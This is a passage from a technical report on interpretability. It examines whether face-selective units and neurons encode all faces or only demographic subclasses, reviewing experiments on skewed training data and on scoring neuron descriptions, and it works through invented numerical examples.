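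Of 1,577 neurons, 417 had such a region. It typically covered 2.5 to 11% of the map, and the faces inside it shared combinations of features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness. The regions also predicted how the neurons responded to new faces. Cao and colleagues call this region-based coding. They also tested the neurons for axis coding and norm-based coding, but neither explained more than a small share of the responses.

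Region coding resembles the subclass hypothesis much more than axis coding does. In one version of the map, men and women lay at different ends of one dimension, and darker-skinned faces clustered in a corner. A neuron with its region in that corner would respond less as skin became lighter, and its response could drop sharply when a series of faces crossed the region's edge. But a region on the map does not have to match a category that people would name. Cao and colleagues report that the neurons did not encode gender as such.

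The researchers smoothed the responses across the map before looking for regions, so a neuron whose activity declined gradually would pass the test as well as one whose activity dropped sharply. Because all 500 photographs showed faces, we also can't tell from the main experiment whether a face outside the region still makes the neuron fire more than an object such as a lamp would. This leaves open whether the neuron encodes only a subclass of faces or responds to all faces, but more strongly to some.

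Artificial units can show both kinds of coding. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* reports region coding in a face recognition network, but notes that units by default encode a linear combination of features from the previous layer, which is axis coding. Both can be true because the shape of a response curve depends on the variable it is plotted against. A unit's activation can rise linearly with the outputs of the previous layer while those outputs change abruptly with apparent age.

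### From monkey faces to human faces

Morphs between two species come close to the test we need, because every image in the series is a face and the viewer has usually seen far more faces of one species. Sigala, Logothetis and Rainer (2011), in *Own-species bias in the representations of monkey and human face categories*, used realistic three-dimensional morphs from monkey faces to human faces. They recorded from neurons in the monkey temporal lobe and tested how monkeys and people perceived the faces.

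Sigala and colleagues found an own-species bias both in single neurons and in the population. For each species, the boundary between "monkey" and "human" was shifted from the middle of the series towards that species' own face, so for a monkey the exact half-and-half blend fell on the human side. They suggest that the shift may reflect visual expertise with one's own species.

Other studies show a similar preference. Bower's *Primates get a neural facial*, in *Science News*, describes brain scans of 10 macaques and 13 people in which both species responded more strongly to faces of their own species. *Fixations Gate Species-Specific Responses to Free Viewing of Faces* reports that most face-selective neurons in the amygdala of both species also responded more strongly to faces of their own species.

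On average, macaque face patches respond less to human faces than to monkey faces. They still respond more to human faces than to objects, as Shi and colleagues confirmed with well over a thousand photographs of people. Similarly, a unit that prefers the faces of white adult men could respond less to other people's faces, but still more than to objects.

*Matching categorical object representations in inferior temporal cortex of man and monkey* reports brain scans suggesting that inferior temporal cortex combines a categorical representation of objects with a continuous one, which also distinguishes the individual members of a category. Similarly, the activation curve of a single unit could jump between faces and non-faces and slope among the faces.

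### When a drop supports a subclass

A curve supports the claim that a unit encodes only adult faces if activation drops to the non-face baseline over a narrow range of ages. With the scatter in the earlier worked example, 20 starting faces are enough to distinguish a retained response of 0 from one of 0.1. If activation instead declines steadily to the baseline, the unit still fails to respond to the youngest faces as faces, but the subclass has no natural age boundary.

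Averaging can make a sharp drop look like a gradual decline. Suppose that activation drops abruptly from 10 to 1 for each of the 20 starting faces, but at a different age for each, spread evenly between 5 and 75. The average curve will be close to a straight line, even though every individual curve has a sharp drop. Plotting a separate curve for each starting face before averaging reveals these drops. It also helps to explain intermediate averages. A mean of 5.5 for five-year-olds could come from 20 faces that all produce about 5.5, or from ten that produce 10 and ten that produce 1. In the second case, the unit may still encode a subclass, but one whose boundary divides the children, perhaps by hair length.

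The stimulus plan includes no ages between 25 and 45, so the results won't show whether a fall in activation between those ages is gradual or sudden. Adding versions aged 30, 35 and 40 for one sex and one ethnic group would take only 60 more pictures.

In a series between two ethnic groups, such as from White to East Asian faces, a single halfway morph would be a poor test. If the unit's boundary is off-centre, as it was for monkeys looking at monkeys, the halfway face will produce nearly the same activation as one end of the series, and the drop could be anywhere between the halfway face and the other end.

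## Whether skewed training data cause the decline

If a tuning curve shows that activation falls steeply for young girls, and the training images contained few of them, the skewed data may have caused the decline. The test pictures of young girls may also differ from the others in hair or brightness, or some faces may activate face-selective units weakly whatever images the network was trained on. Results from a single network fit all of these explanations, so a researcher has to retrain the network on a different mix of faces to test whether the training data are responsible.

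### The deciding experiment

The experiment needs several copies of one architecture, each trained on the same number of faces but with a different ethnic mix. One training set might be 90% White, another 90% East Asian, and a third half White and half East Asian. All copies then receive the same test pictures. If the training mix causes the decline, activation should be weakest for whichever group was rare in that copy's training set. If the test pictures cause it, activation should be weakest for the same group in every copy.

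Both causes can contribute. The numbers in this invented example are mean activations of face-selective units, and the non-face baseline is 1 in every copy.

| Training faces | White test faces | East Asian test faces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% White | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Half White, half East Asian | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 90% East Asian | 7 | 9 | −2 |

From the first copy alone, we might blame the training data for the whole gap of 4. The part that moves with the training majority is half the difference between the gaps in the two skewed copies, (4 − (−2)) / 2 = 3. The part that stays with the pictures is the average of those gaps, (4 + (−2)) / 2 = 1, which is also the gap in the balanced copy. Balancing the training set would therefore leave a small gap, perhaps because the White faces in the test are better lit. (This calculation assumes that the two parts simply add up and that activations have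 similar scales in all copies.)

Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020) point out in *InsideBias* that networks with the same architecture learn different filters even from the same data, because training can start from different random values. A face-selective unit in one copy of the network therefore has no exact counterpart in another, so units can't be matched one to one. The researcher can instead apply the same selection rule to every copy, such as an AUC above 0.95 for faces against non-faces, and average over all the units that pass. The faces used for selection should be balanced, since a mostly White set would favour units that respond more strongly to White faces.

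Each training mix also needs several copies of the network, trained from different random starts, because a single copy may respond more strongly to one group by chance. For a claim about training data, each copy counts as one independent observation, so using ten thousand test pictures can't make up for training only one copy per mix.

### Weak activation, confused people and missed faces

Skewed training data could weaken activation for faces from an underrepresented group, make the network worse at telling individuals in that group apart, or make it fail to detect their faces at all. Each can occur without the others, and studies often measure only one.

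The first unit in the earlier worked example responds more weakly to children but still detects nearly all of them. If its output were 6 for every child, it could not be used to tell one child from another. Similarly, people are worse at recognising individuals from other ethnic groups (the other-race effect), but they can still see that these people have faces.

### Gender classifiers with a 90% majority

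Serna and colleagues ran the decisive experiment on whether skewed training data weaken activation, using networks that classify a face as a man's or a woman's. Their photographs came from DiveFace, a collection of 72,000 images of 24,000 people in three broad groups. Group A has origins in East Asia, group B in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and group C in Europe, including people of European origin in the Americas. The researchers acknowledge that three categories are very few for the world's thousands of ethnic groups.

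Each copy learned from 18,000 images. For three copies, one group supplied 90% of the images and the other two supplied 5% each, or 900 images. A fourth copy learned from 6,000 images of each group. Men and women were equally common throughout. The researchers trained four such copies of each of two small architectures, a VGG-type network with about 660,000 adjustable parameters and a ResNet-type network with about 370,000. They tested all eight copies on 18,000 images of people who were not in the training sets.

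All six copies trained on skewed data classified gender most accurately for the majority group in their training data, at 95.7 to 97.0%, compared with 92.5 to 95.4% for the rare groups. In both architectures, the advantage shifted to whichever group was the majority, although 900 images were evidently enough to reach most of the majority group's accuracy.

To measure activation, Serna and colleagues average each channel's map over all its positions and take the highest of these averages in a layer:

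*λ* = maxᵢ *Āᵢ*

Here *Āᵢ* is the average activation of channel *i*. They compute *λ* for each image and average it over the images of a group. (They also tried averaging over the channels, but the maximum worked better.) The activation ratio then compares the groups with the lowest and highest scores:

*Λ* = minₖ *λₖ* / maxₖ *λₖ*

A ratio of 1 means that all groups *k* have the same score. Serna and colleagues call a network biased if its ratio falls below a chosen threshold, and they recommend looking at the final layers. They calculated the ratio for the last convolutional layer from only 15 face images, an average of five per group. The VGG-type copies gave these results:

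| Training faces | Group A | Group B | Group C | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% group A | 2.90 | 2.89 | 2.41 | 0.83 |
| 90% group B | 2.24 | 3.25 | 2.61 | 0.69 |
| 90% group C | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.86 | 0.82 |
| One third each | 2.49 | 2.67 | 2.51 | 0.93 |

In the ResNet-type network, the ratios were 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90 for the skewed copies and 0.99 for the balanced one. A threshold between 0.90 and 0.93 would therefore separate all six skewed copies from the two balanced ones, but nobody could have known this before seeing the results.

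The order of the groups is better evidence than the ratios. In all three skewed VGG copies, the training majority has the highest score. If only the pictures mattered, the same group would have come first each time. The earlier calculation, applied to each pair of groups, shows that the part of the gap that moves with the training majority is 0.51 for groups A and B, 0.50 for A and C, and 0.49 for B and C. Each is about a fifth of a typical score in the balanced copy. With 15 pictures and one copy per mix, the close agreement between these values may be partly luck, but their direction is hard to explain without the training data.

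Skewed training did not lower activation for every rare group. When group A supplied 90% of the training images, it scored 2.90 and group B scored 2.89. Group C, which was equally rare, scored only 2.41. The choice of the 15 pictures may have raised group B's score, which was also the highest in the balanced copy. Comparing only groups A and B in this copy would not have revealed the skew. The gap was almost as small in one ResNet copy, where the majority, group C, scored 2.35 and group B scored 2.32.

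In the same study, Serna and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, which avoid the usual confounds of photographs. They trained 30 copies of a network, each on data skewed towards a different combination of digit and colour. In one copy, for example, 90% of the sevens might be red. The test digits were red, green and blue in equal shares. The skewed copies tended to respond more strongly to the colour that was common in training, while a copy trained on equal shares responded about equally to all three. This makes it more plausible that the training mix also caused the changes in the face experiment.

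### The most active channel and the missing baseline

The score *λ* can come from a different channel for each picture, because it uses whichever channel is most active. If one channel in a layer outputs 3 for group A and 0 for group B, and another does the reverse, both groups score 3 and the ratio is 1, even though each channel responds to only one group. The measure could therefore miss the narrow units that our test is meant to find.

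Serna and colleagues also report no scores for images without faces, so the activation ratio has no non-face baseline. In the VGG copy trained mostly on group B, group A scored 2.24 and group B 3.25, which gives the ratio of 0.69. If images without faces averaged 0, the retained response for group A would also be 0.69. If they averaged 2, it would be (2.24 − 2) / (3.25 − 2) = 0.19. Because the networks were trained only on faces, they never had to distinguish faces from anything else. Their most active channels might respond to beards or lipstick, or even as strongly to a lamp as to a face.

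Weaker activation did not lead to mistakes on these 15 pictures. Every copy assigned an average probability of at least 0.999 to the correct gender for each group. Serna and colleagues see this as an advantage of their method, because it can reveal a skew using only pictures that the network classifies correctly. This is useful for an audit, but the result also shows that activation can drop by almost a third without changing the network's decision.

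The result also depends on the layer. The differences between common and rare groups were largest in the last layers. In the first layers, group B had considerably lower activation than the other groups, mainly in the copies trained mostly on group B. Someone who examined only the first layers could have concluded that being common in the training data lowers activation.

### Recognition after training on one group

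Much of the research on face networks and ethnicity concerns telling individuals apart. As early as 2016, Farzmahdi, Rajaei and colleagues claimed in *A specialized face-processing network* that their six-layer model of the monkey face patches explains human phenomena including the other-race effect.

Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, trained copies of one architecture on White faces, Black faces or both. For each copy, they measured the share of same-person pairs it recognised at the threshold where it accepted 1% of different-person pairs.

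| Training faces | White test faces | Black test faces |
|---|---|---|
| White | 79.2% | 34.3% |
| Black | 28.9% | 84.3% |

The disadvantage moved to the group that was missing from training. By the same calculation as before, about 50 percentage points of the gap depended on which faces were used in training, and about 5 points in favour of Black faces came from the pictures themselves.

But the training sets differed in more than race. The White faces came from a collection with 336 people and the Black faces from one with 10,409. Each copy's own-race test used other people from its training collection, so familiar cameras and lighting could have helped it. Nagpal and colleagues therefore also tested the copies on photographs from the internet. On White faces, training on Black faces instead of White ones reduced performance by around 22%. In the original test, the same change had reduced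 it from 79.2% to 28.9%, a loss of almost two thirds. Differences between the collections probably account for much of the loss in the original test, but not all of it.

Nagpal and colleagues also mapped which parts of the face the last convolutional layer responded to. The copy trained on White faces used the whole face, especially its outline, while the copy trained on Black faces used the lips and the area above the eyes. The copy trained on both used all of these regions. A skewed training set may thus change which features a network relies on, and those features may be less informative for faces from a group that is rare in the set. The maps illustrate this possibility, but they show too few example faces to test it well.

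The experiments that Nagpal and colleagues list are less informative about age, because they test each copy trained on a single age group only on faces from that group. The researchers also examined networks trained on millions of images of a more varied mix of people. These networks generalised well, but differences between age groups remained a major problem.

### More experience with one kind of face

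Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, varied the amount of training data instead of the mix. They tested every combination of eight set numbers of people, from 2 to 1,000, and eight set numbers of images per person, from 1 to 300. They trained 30 networks for each of the 40 combinations with up to 100 people and one for each of the other 24, for a total of 1,224. All the networks were trained only on faces of White adults.

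Guy and colleagues tested how well the network judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They measured performance with an AUC, here the probability that the network scores a random same-person pair as more similar than a random different-person pair. They compared the AUC for White adults with that for Asian adults, and the AUC for adults with that for infants aged four to six months.

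| Training images | AUC for White minus Asian faces | AUC for adult minus infant faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.073 | 0.028 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.088 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.164 | 0.124 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.175 | 0.191 |

The differences in the first row were not statistically significant. Both gaps then grew with experience, mainly because the networks became much better at recognising White adults. They improved much less on Asian and infant faces. Something similar could happen in a face-selective unit. A retained response of 0.5 for children might mean that training weakened the response to children, or that it doubled the response to adults and left the response to children unchanged. Measuring the unit at several points during training would distinguish the two.

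Every network was trained on White adult faces, so the results don't show whether the gaps would reverse after training on other faces. The Asian or infant pairs could themselves be harder to tell apart, which would show only once a network was good enough to tell any faces apart. The infant photographs also came from the laboratory's own collection, so they may differ from the adult photographs in more than age.

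In one part of the study, Guy and colleagues controlled for some of these problems by turning the same photographs upside down, which leaves brightness, contrast and hair unchanged. With 1,000 to 9,999 training images, this lowered the AUC by 0.089 for White faces and by 0.047 for Asian faces. The networks recognised upright White faces better than upright Asian faces, so their performance on White faces had further to fall, but the difference remained when the researchers divided the loss by the upright performance. This suggests that the networks had specialised in upright White faces.

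Guy and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by other researchers in which networks trained on Asian faces recognised Asian faces better than White ones. They report that, in a 2025 study by Akbari and Dobs, training on both Asian and White faces substantially reduced this other-race effect. These findings and those of Nagpal and colleagues are fairly strong evidence that the mix of faces in the training data affects how well a network recognises individuals. They are weaker evidence that the mix affects face-selective units, because a network can mistake one person for another while these units still respond strongly to both faces.

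### One network and two groups of viewers

Wang, Sliwinska and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races*, tested people and the network VGG-Face on faces of Asian, Black and White men. VGG-Face had learned to recognise people from 2.6 million images. Its last layers distinguished White individuals best, then Black individuals, then Asian individuals. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the predominance of White faces in the training images. That is plausible, but they tested only one network with one training set, so they can't rule out that the pairs of Asian faces were harder to tell apart regardless of the training data.

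Their brain-scan study is closer to the experiment that would settle the question. They showed the same photographs to 28 participants who grew up in East Asia and 29 White participants who grew up in Western Europe. An effect of experience should reverse between the two groups, while an effect of the pictures should be the same in both.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of each. In two face-selective regions, the spatial pattern of the response was more similar across participants when they saw faces of their own race. The effect was modest, and in the fusiform face area it was clear only for Asian participants looking at Asian faces.

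They also measured adaptation, which in such scans is a weaker response to a repeated face than to a series of different faces. Adaptation was stronger for Asian faces, to the same degree in White and Asian participants. If only Asian participants had taken part, this could easily have been mistaken for an effect of familiarity with their own group. Because White participants showed it too, it more likely came from the photographs.

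It is unclear whether own-race faces also produce a larger response overall. Of the earlier scanning studies that Wang and colleagues review, some found a larger response, some found one only with certain tasks or images, and others found no difference. Even consistent results would describe whole brain regions rather than single neurons.

*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* reports a test relevant to the subclass hypothesis. Units in a face recognition network were selected because their activation differed between individuals of one race, for example Caucasian. A classifier using these units could also tell apart individuals of other races. Units selected with faces of one gender likewise worked for the other. So at least as a group, these units were useful beyond the race or gender used to select them.

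The article gives no figures for these checks in its main text, so the units may have worked less well for the other groups. It also notes that its results concern differences between individuals, not between faces and objects. A unit could help distinguish two Asian women and still activate less for both than for a chair.

### Face selectivity before and after training

A network can contain face-selective units before it has learned anything. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave 100 copies of AlexNet random connections and showed them faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. In the last convolutional layer, about 250 of the 43,264 units per copy responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. These units also responded more to faces in image sets that had not been used to select them. Baek and colleagues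 suggest that faces have a simple configuration that most objects lack, so some random combinations of filters respond to it.

The deciding experiment should therefore include untrained copies of the network. If their face-selective units respond less to elderly faces than to young ones, at least part of the decline doesn't depend on the training data. Baek and colleagues did not compare groups of faces, so we don't know whether this happens.

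The researchers examined how training changes face selectivity by training networks on three versions of ImageNet. One had 500 categories without recognisable faces, another was the original, and the third was the original with extra faces added. Compared with the untrained copies, average face selectivity fell after training on the first two versions and rose after training on the third. The original ImageNet contains faces but has no category for them, so having faces in the training images was not enough to strengthen the selectivity of these units.

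Baek and colleagues tested detection by training a classifier to separate faces from other pictures using only the network's face-selective units. Compared with the untrained network, the classifier did better when the network had been trained with the added faces and worse when it had been trained without faces. The number of face-selective units fell even when the training images included faces. To explain this, the researchers suggest that training sharpened the strongly selective units while the weakly selective ones lost their preference.

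This experiment tests how training data affect detection, but it varies the number of faces the network sees, not their demographic mix. If removing all faces from training worsens face detection, removing nearly all elderly faces may worsen the detection of elderly people, though the loss could be far smaller because elderly faces share most features with younger ones. The training experiments described above include no results on how the miss rate for a rare group changes with the training mix.

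### Sex, age and ethnicity together

None of these studies varies sex, age and ethnicity for a single face-selective unit, let alone with different mixes of training data. Krug and Stober come closest. They test 126 combinations of race, age and gender, but compare activation patterns across whole layers. In all three of their ImageNet networks, age made the largest difference. The patterns changed gradually from one age group to the next, and were often most distinct for children under three and people over 70.

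Krug and Stober tested several architectures to find biases that don't depend on the architecture and so would come from the data. However, the three networks were also tested on the same faces, which could produce shared biases too. Age could make the largest difference even if the training images had been balanced, and Krug and Stober suspect that skin texture and face shape explain much of the effect. They plan to examine networks trained on other data. Gender differences were less consistent. They were clear in the two more complex networks but small in VGG16. All three networks learned from ImageNet, so the training images alone can't explain that contrast.

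The missing experiment would be large but feasible, since it would require 90 networks, far fewer than Guy and colleagues trained. Two sexes, two age ranges (children and adults) and two ethnic groups give eight groups of faces. In each of eight training sets, a different group could supply 65% of the faces and the other seven 5% each. A ninth set could contain equal shares. Each set would be used to train ten copies of the network. All copies should also learn to distinguish faces from other things, so that their face-selective units serve a task in which missing a face is an error.

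The researcher would then calculate each group's retained response and miss rate in every copy. In the copies trained mostly on White men, White girls differ from the majority in sex and age, and East Asian girls also differ in ethnicity. If activation falls a little further with each difference, and the order reverses in the copies trained mostly on East Asian girls, the training mix explains the decline. For this comparison, the researcher should choose the training majority as the reference group in advance. Otherwise, a group that scores highest only because of its pictures, as group B may have done in the gender classifiers, could become the reference group in every copy and hide the reversal.

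## Whether "face" is the right description of the unit

Retained responses and miss rates compare groups of faces, but they don't show whether "face" describes a unit better than "white man's face" or "round shape with dark spots". To find out, we have to score all three descriptions against the same activations. White men's faces are faces, and nearly all faces are round shapes with dark spots, so a useful score must fall both when a description is too narrow and when it is too broad. Many common scores fall in only one of these cases.

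### A unit for pets

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, fitted 19 published methods for judging such descriptions into one framework. In the simplest case, each image has two properties: the unit is active or not, and the description applies or not. A good description predicts which images activate the unit. Three of the scores are:

- *Recall*: of the images that activate the unit, the share that fit the description.
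- *Precision*: of the images that fit the description, the share that activate the unit.
- *Intersection over union* (IoU): the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

These definitions of recall and precision are the reverse of the usual ones. Recall usually means the share of faces that the unit detects, which treats the unit as a detector of faces. Oikarinen and colleagues call that share precision, because they treat the description as a predictor of the unit's activation. Below, precision has their meaning, so the miss rate for faces is 1 minus precision.

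Their example is a unit that responds only to pets. It activates for the test images of two dogs and a cat, but not for those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of recall, precision and IoU, only IoU is highest for "pet" alone. "Animal" also has perfect recall, because every image that activates the unit shows an animal, and "dog" also has perfect precision, because every dog activates the unit.

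### The same scores for a face unit

In an invented example, a set of 1,000 images contains 40 faces of white men, 60 other faces, 50 round things with dark spots (such as clocks and buttons) and 850 images of other things. A unit is active for all 40 white men, 36 of the other faces and 10 of the round things, or 86 images in total.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man's face | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
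| Face | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Round shape with dark spots | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The best description of the unit depends on the score used. "Round shapes" has the highest recall, "white men's faces" the highest precision, and "face" the highest IoU. The IoU for "face" is 76 / 110, because 76 faces activate the unit and 110 images show a face, activate the unit, or both.

"Face" is the best of these three descriptions, but the unit misses none of the white men and 24 of the 60 other faces, or 40%. The IoU of 0.69 doesn't show this difference, since misses spread evenly over all groups could give the same value. Even with the best description, it is still necessary to report the miss rate for each group.

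IoU also depends on which images are in the test set. A second unit might be active only for white men's faces. For this unit, "face" has an IoU of 0.40, which is clearly poor, if 40 of the 100 faces are white men's, but an IoU of 0.90 if 90 of them are. "White man's face" would score 1 in both cases, but a researcher who never thought of that description would probably be satisfied with 0.90. Similarly, if the test set contains no clocks or buttons, "face" and "round shape with dark spots" apply to the same images, so no score can distinguish them.

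### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues used the two kinds of error to test the scores. They start with a unit, its best description, and a list of which inputs fit that description.

In the missing-labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues delete each positive label with a probability of one half. For "face", about half of the faces would then count as non-faces, which makes the description too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add positive labels to randomly chosen inputs until there are about twice as many positive labels, which makes the description too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. They rescale the score to run from 0 to 1 and count how often it falls by more than 0.001.

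They applied 18 scores to units from image and language models, and also to simulated units whose activations match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of the units in every version of the tests. These are some of the results for real units:

| Score | Falls after labels are deleted | Falls after labels are added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
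| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Difference between mean activations | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

The other scores that passed were cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

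Random deletion differs from skewed training data because a random half of all faces includes people from every group, while "white man's face" leaves out whole groups. For a unit that responds to all faces and nothing else, this difference doesn't affect recall, precision or IoU, which depend only on how many images fall into each category. Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories and got essentially the same results.

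Most of the failures come from rare concepts. When a simulated concept applied to more than 10% of the inputs, every score except recall passed the extra-labels test. As concepts became rarer, the failing scores changed less. Faces made up 35% of the images in the 2012 experiment, so the accuracy Le and colleagues reported would probably have fallen if "face" had been much too broad. In an ordinary collection, where faces may be far less common, accuracy would be a poor guide to whether "face" is too broad.

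### A good measure for groups can be a bad one for descriptions

The AUC, used earlier to compare each group's faces with non-faces, can also score a description. It is then the probability that an image that fits the description activates the unit more than one that does not. Oikarinen and colleagues call this the inverse AUC. It fell for only 52.8% of the real units in the missing-labels test.

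A description can have a high AUC even if it leaves out most of the faces a unit responds to. Suppose that a unit responds equally to all 100 faces in the invented test set and less to the other 900 images. The description "white man's face" does not fit 960 of the images, and 60 of these are faces that tie with the white men's. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (900 + 30) / 960 = 0.97. With 9,000 non-faces instead of 900, the AUC rises to 0.997, while the IoU remains at 0.40.

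This doesn't undermine the use of AUC for comparing groups, because each group's AUC compares its faces only with non-face images.

Correlation is a better choice for graded activations because it needs no threshold. Suppose activation is 10 for the 40 white men, 6 for the 60 other faces and 1 for everything else. The activations then have a correlation of 0.95 with "face", coded as 1 or 0, and 0.82 with "white man's face". If activation for the other faces is 2 instead of 6, the correlations are 0.71 and 0.99. The two descriptions tie when the other faces retain about 0.4 of the response. With 90 white men and 10 other people, the tie would be at about 0.5. The retained response at which a face unit becomes a subclass unit therefore depends on the set of images, but correlation gives a definite answer for any stated set.

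Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units with a known function, such as those in the last layer of a classifier, which each represent one class. They measured how consistently correct descriptions scored above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, while IoU and the F1 score reached 0.81 and recall 0.67. Cosine similarity was close behind correlation, but it is sensitive to a unit's average activation, so it has the same problem as the raw ratio of two means.

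### What the top images leave out

Researchers often judge a description of a unit by asking people whether it fits the images that activate the unit most. Oikarinen and colleagues say this may be the most common method. It measures only recall, so it can't show that a description is too broad. The top images may all show faces even if the unit doesn't respond to most faces.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose that women made up half of the 13,026 faces in the 2012 test, and that the unit's activation averaged 9 for women and 10 for men, with a standard deviation of 1. Only about two of the top 48 images would show women. Anyone looking at those 48 might conclude that the unit responds only to men's faces, since a unit that did would produce nearly the same set of images. Yet this unit's retained response for women would be 0.89, and with a threshold of 3 it would miss almost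 none of their faces.

The top images show where activation is highest, but not how far it can fall before the unit stops distinguishing faces from other things. For example, Gale and colleagues examined a unit that missed most butterflies even though its top images were almost all butterflies.

Some researchers add random images to the top ones. In the version that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, 25 inputs came from the top 0.2% and 25 were random. With this sample, correlation went from being one of the best scores to a failing one, and it decreased for only 60.3% of the units in the extra-labels test. If 1% of a collection shows faces, 25 random images will include no faces in about 78% of samples. Such a sample will therefore rarely contain the missed faces, which are the ones we need to see.

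A more direct check is to collect new examples of the label and count how many activate the unit. This share is the unit's sensitivity, which is what this report means by precision. It matters for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a layer's activations into interpretable components. If a feature was labelled "face" from its top images, the label describes only the images someone looked at until the feature is tested on several hundred new faces from each group.

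Sensitivity alone can't reject a label that is too narrow, such as "white man's face", because a unit that detects all faces also responds to every new picture of a white man. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that this is a general weakness of tests with generated images, which usually take their labels from the prompt. A picture generated from "a busy office" may well contain faces, but nobody has labelled it "face". The stimulus plan largely avoids this problem because raters judge the attributes of every face. Someone should also check the comparison pictures for faces, including small ones on posters and screens.

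### Images that excite face neurons without looking like faces

Whether "face" or "round shape with dark spots" better describes the unit depends on how it responds to non-faces that resemble faces. Lamps and trees are too easy to tell apart from faces to settle this. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) studied neurons in the brain and searched for the hardest cases they could find.

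Face neurons may encode the meaning "face" or visual features that faces usually have. *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces*, a plain-language summary by Bardon, illustrates the difference with an imaginary "tennis neuron". A neuron that encoded the meaning "tennis" would respond to a racket and to a tennis ball, which look nothing alike, but not to a lemon, which looks rather like the ball.

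The search used an algorithm called XDream. It showed a macaque a set of noise-like pictures from an image generator and recorded how strongly a neuron, or a small cluster of neurons, fired to each. It then kept the pictures that produced the strongest responses, combined and varied them, and showed the monkey the next generation. The algorithm used no model of the neuron, and the generator was not limited to realistic objects.

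Bardon and colleagues called a neuron a face neuron if its response to faces was more than three times its response to objects, with background activity subtracted. They left out a face patch further back in the brain, whose neurons respond to single eyes instead of whole faces. The main analysis included 39 pictures evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for neurons that responded more strongly to other things.

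The evolved pictures activated face neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did, and sometimes more strongly. One neuron fired 26 spikes per second above background for human faces, 4 below for objects, and 64 above for its evolved pictures. On a scale where the response to objects is 0 and the response to faces is 1, its retained response to the evolved pictures was (64 + 4) / (26 + 4) = 2.3.

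People recruited online then judged the pictures in six experiments. Two of them asked directly about faces:

| Pictures | "Is there a face in this image?" (yes) | How face-like, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the image generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 5% | 1.2 |

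The redrawn faces serve as a control. Most people still saw faces in them even though they have the same smeary look as the evolved pictures, so the generator's style can't explain the low ratings.

The other experiments gave similar results. People asked to describe the pictures evolved for face neurons in one word said "monkey" 14% of the time and "face" 4% of the time. When "face" was one of five options, they chose it 44% of the time for these pictures, compared with 97% for photographs of faces and 27% for pictures evolved for other neurons. When asked to click on the mouth in these pictures, they agreed much less on its location than they did for real faces.

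Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features that go along with faces, but not to the meaning "face". The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the neurons were recorded in monkeys while the judgements came from people, and a macaque may see a face in a picture where people don't. However, people gave photographs of monkey faces ratings of at least 3, so the evolved pictures were not simply monkey faces.

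I think the result counts against "face" as a complete description of the unit, but much less against it as the best short description. The search looks for the most extreme counterexample among a vast number of possible pictures, and would probably find one for almost any detector, including a very good one. For ordinary photographs, the firing of face neurons correlated with how face-like people found the picture (0.44 on average, compared with −0.07 for other neurons). Among photographs of objects alone, more face-selective neurons also tended to follow these ratings more closely. Bardon and colleagues themselves say that the neurons may well serve to detect faces, and that only intervening in the brain could test this.

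In an artificial network, the search is easier because the experimenter can calculate how each pixel affects the activation. The synthetic picture that Le and colleagues obtained looked like a face, but one such result doesn't rule out that unrecognizable pictures could activate the unit just as strongly. A better test would be to run the search from many starting points and have people rate how much each result looks like a face.

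### Illusory faces, headless bodies and a second signal

Everyday objects that look like faces provide a less artificial test. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports that most sites in the human brain that responded selectively to these objects also responded selectively to human faces, although the responses to the objects were much smaller.

However, *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* found that, in monkeys, the cells' selectivity for objects that look like faces came mainly from the objects' parts, such as small round shapes, and less from their face-like arrangement. To test a unit for this, a researcher can take a picture of an electrical outlet or a clock that looks like a face, move its parts around within the outline, and compare the activation before and after. If the activation hardly changes,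 "round shape with dark spots" describes the unit better than "face-like arrangement".

*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, by Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone, reports that category-selective neurons were also sensitive to common relationships between objects in the animal's environment, such as bodies appearing with faces. A set of non-faces should therefore include bodies without visible heads, especially if the photographs of faces show shoulders and clothes.

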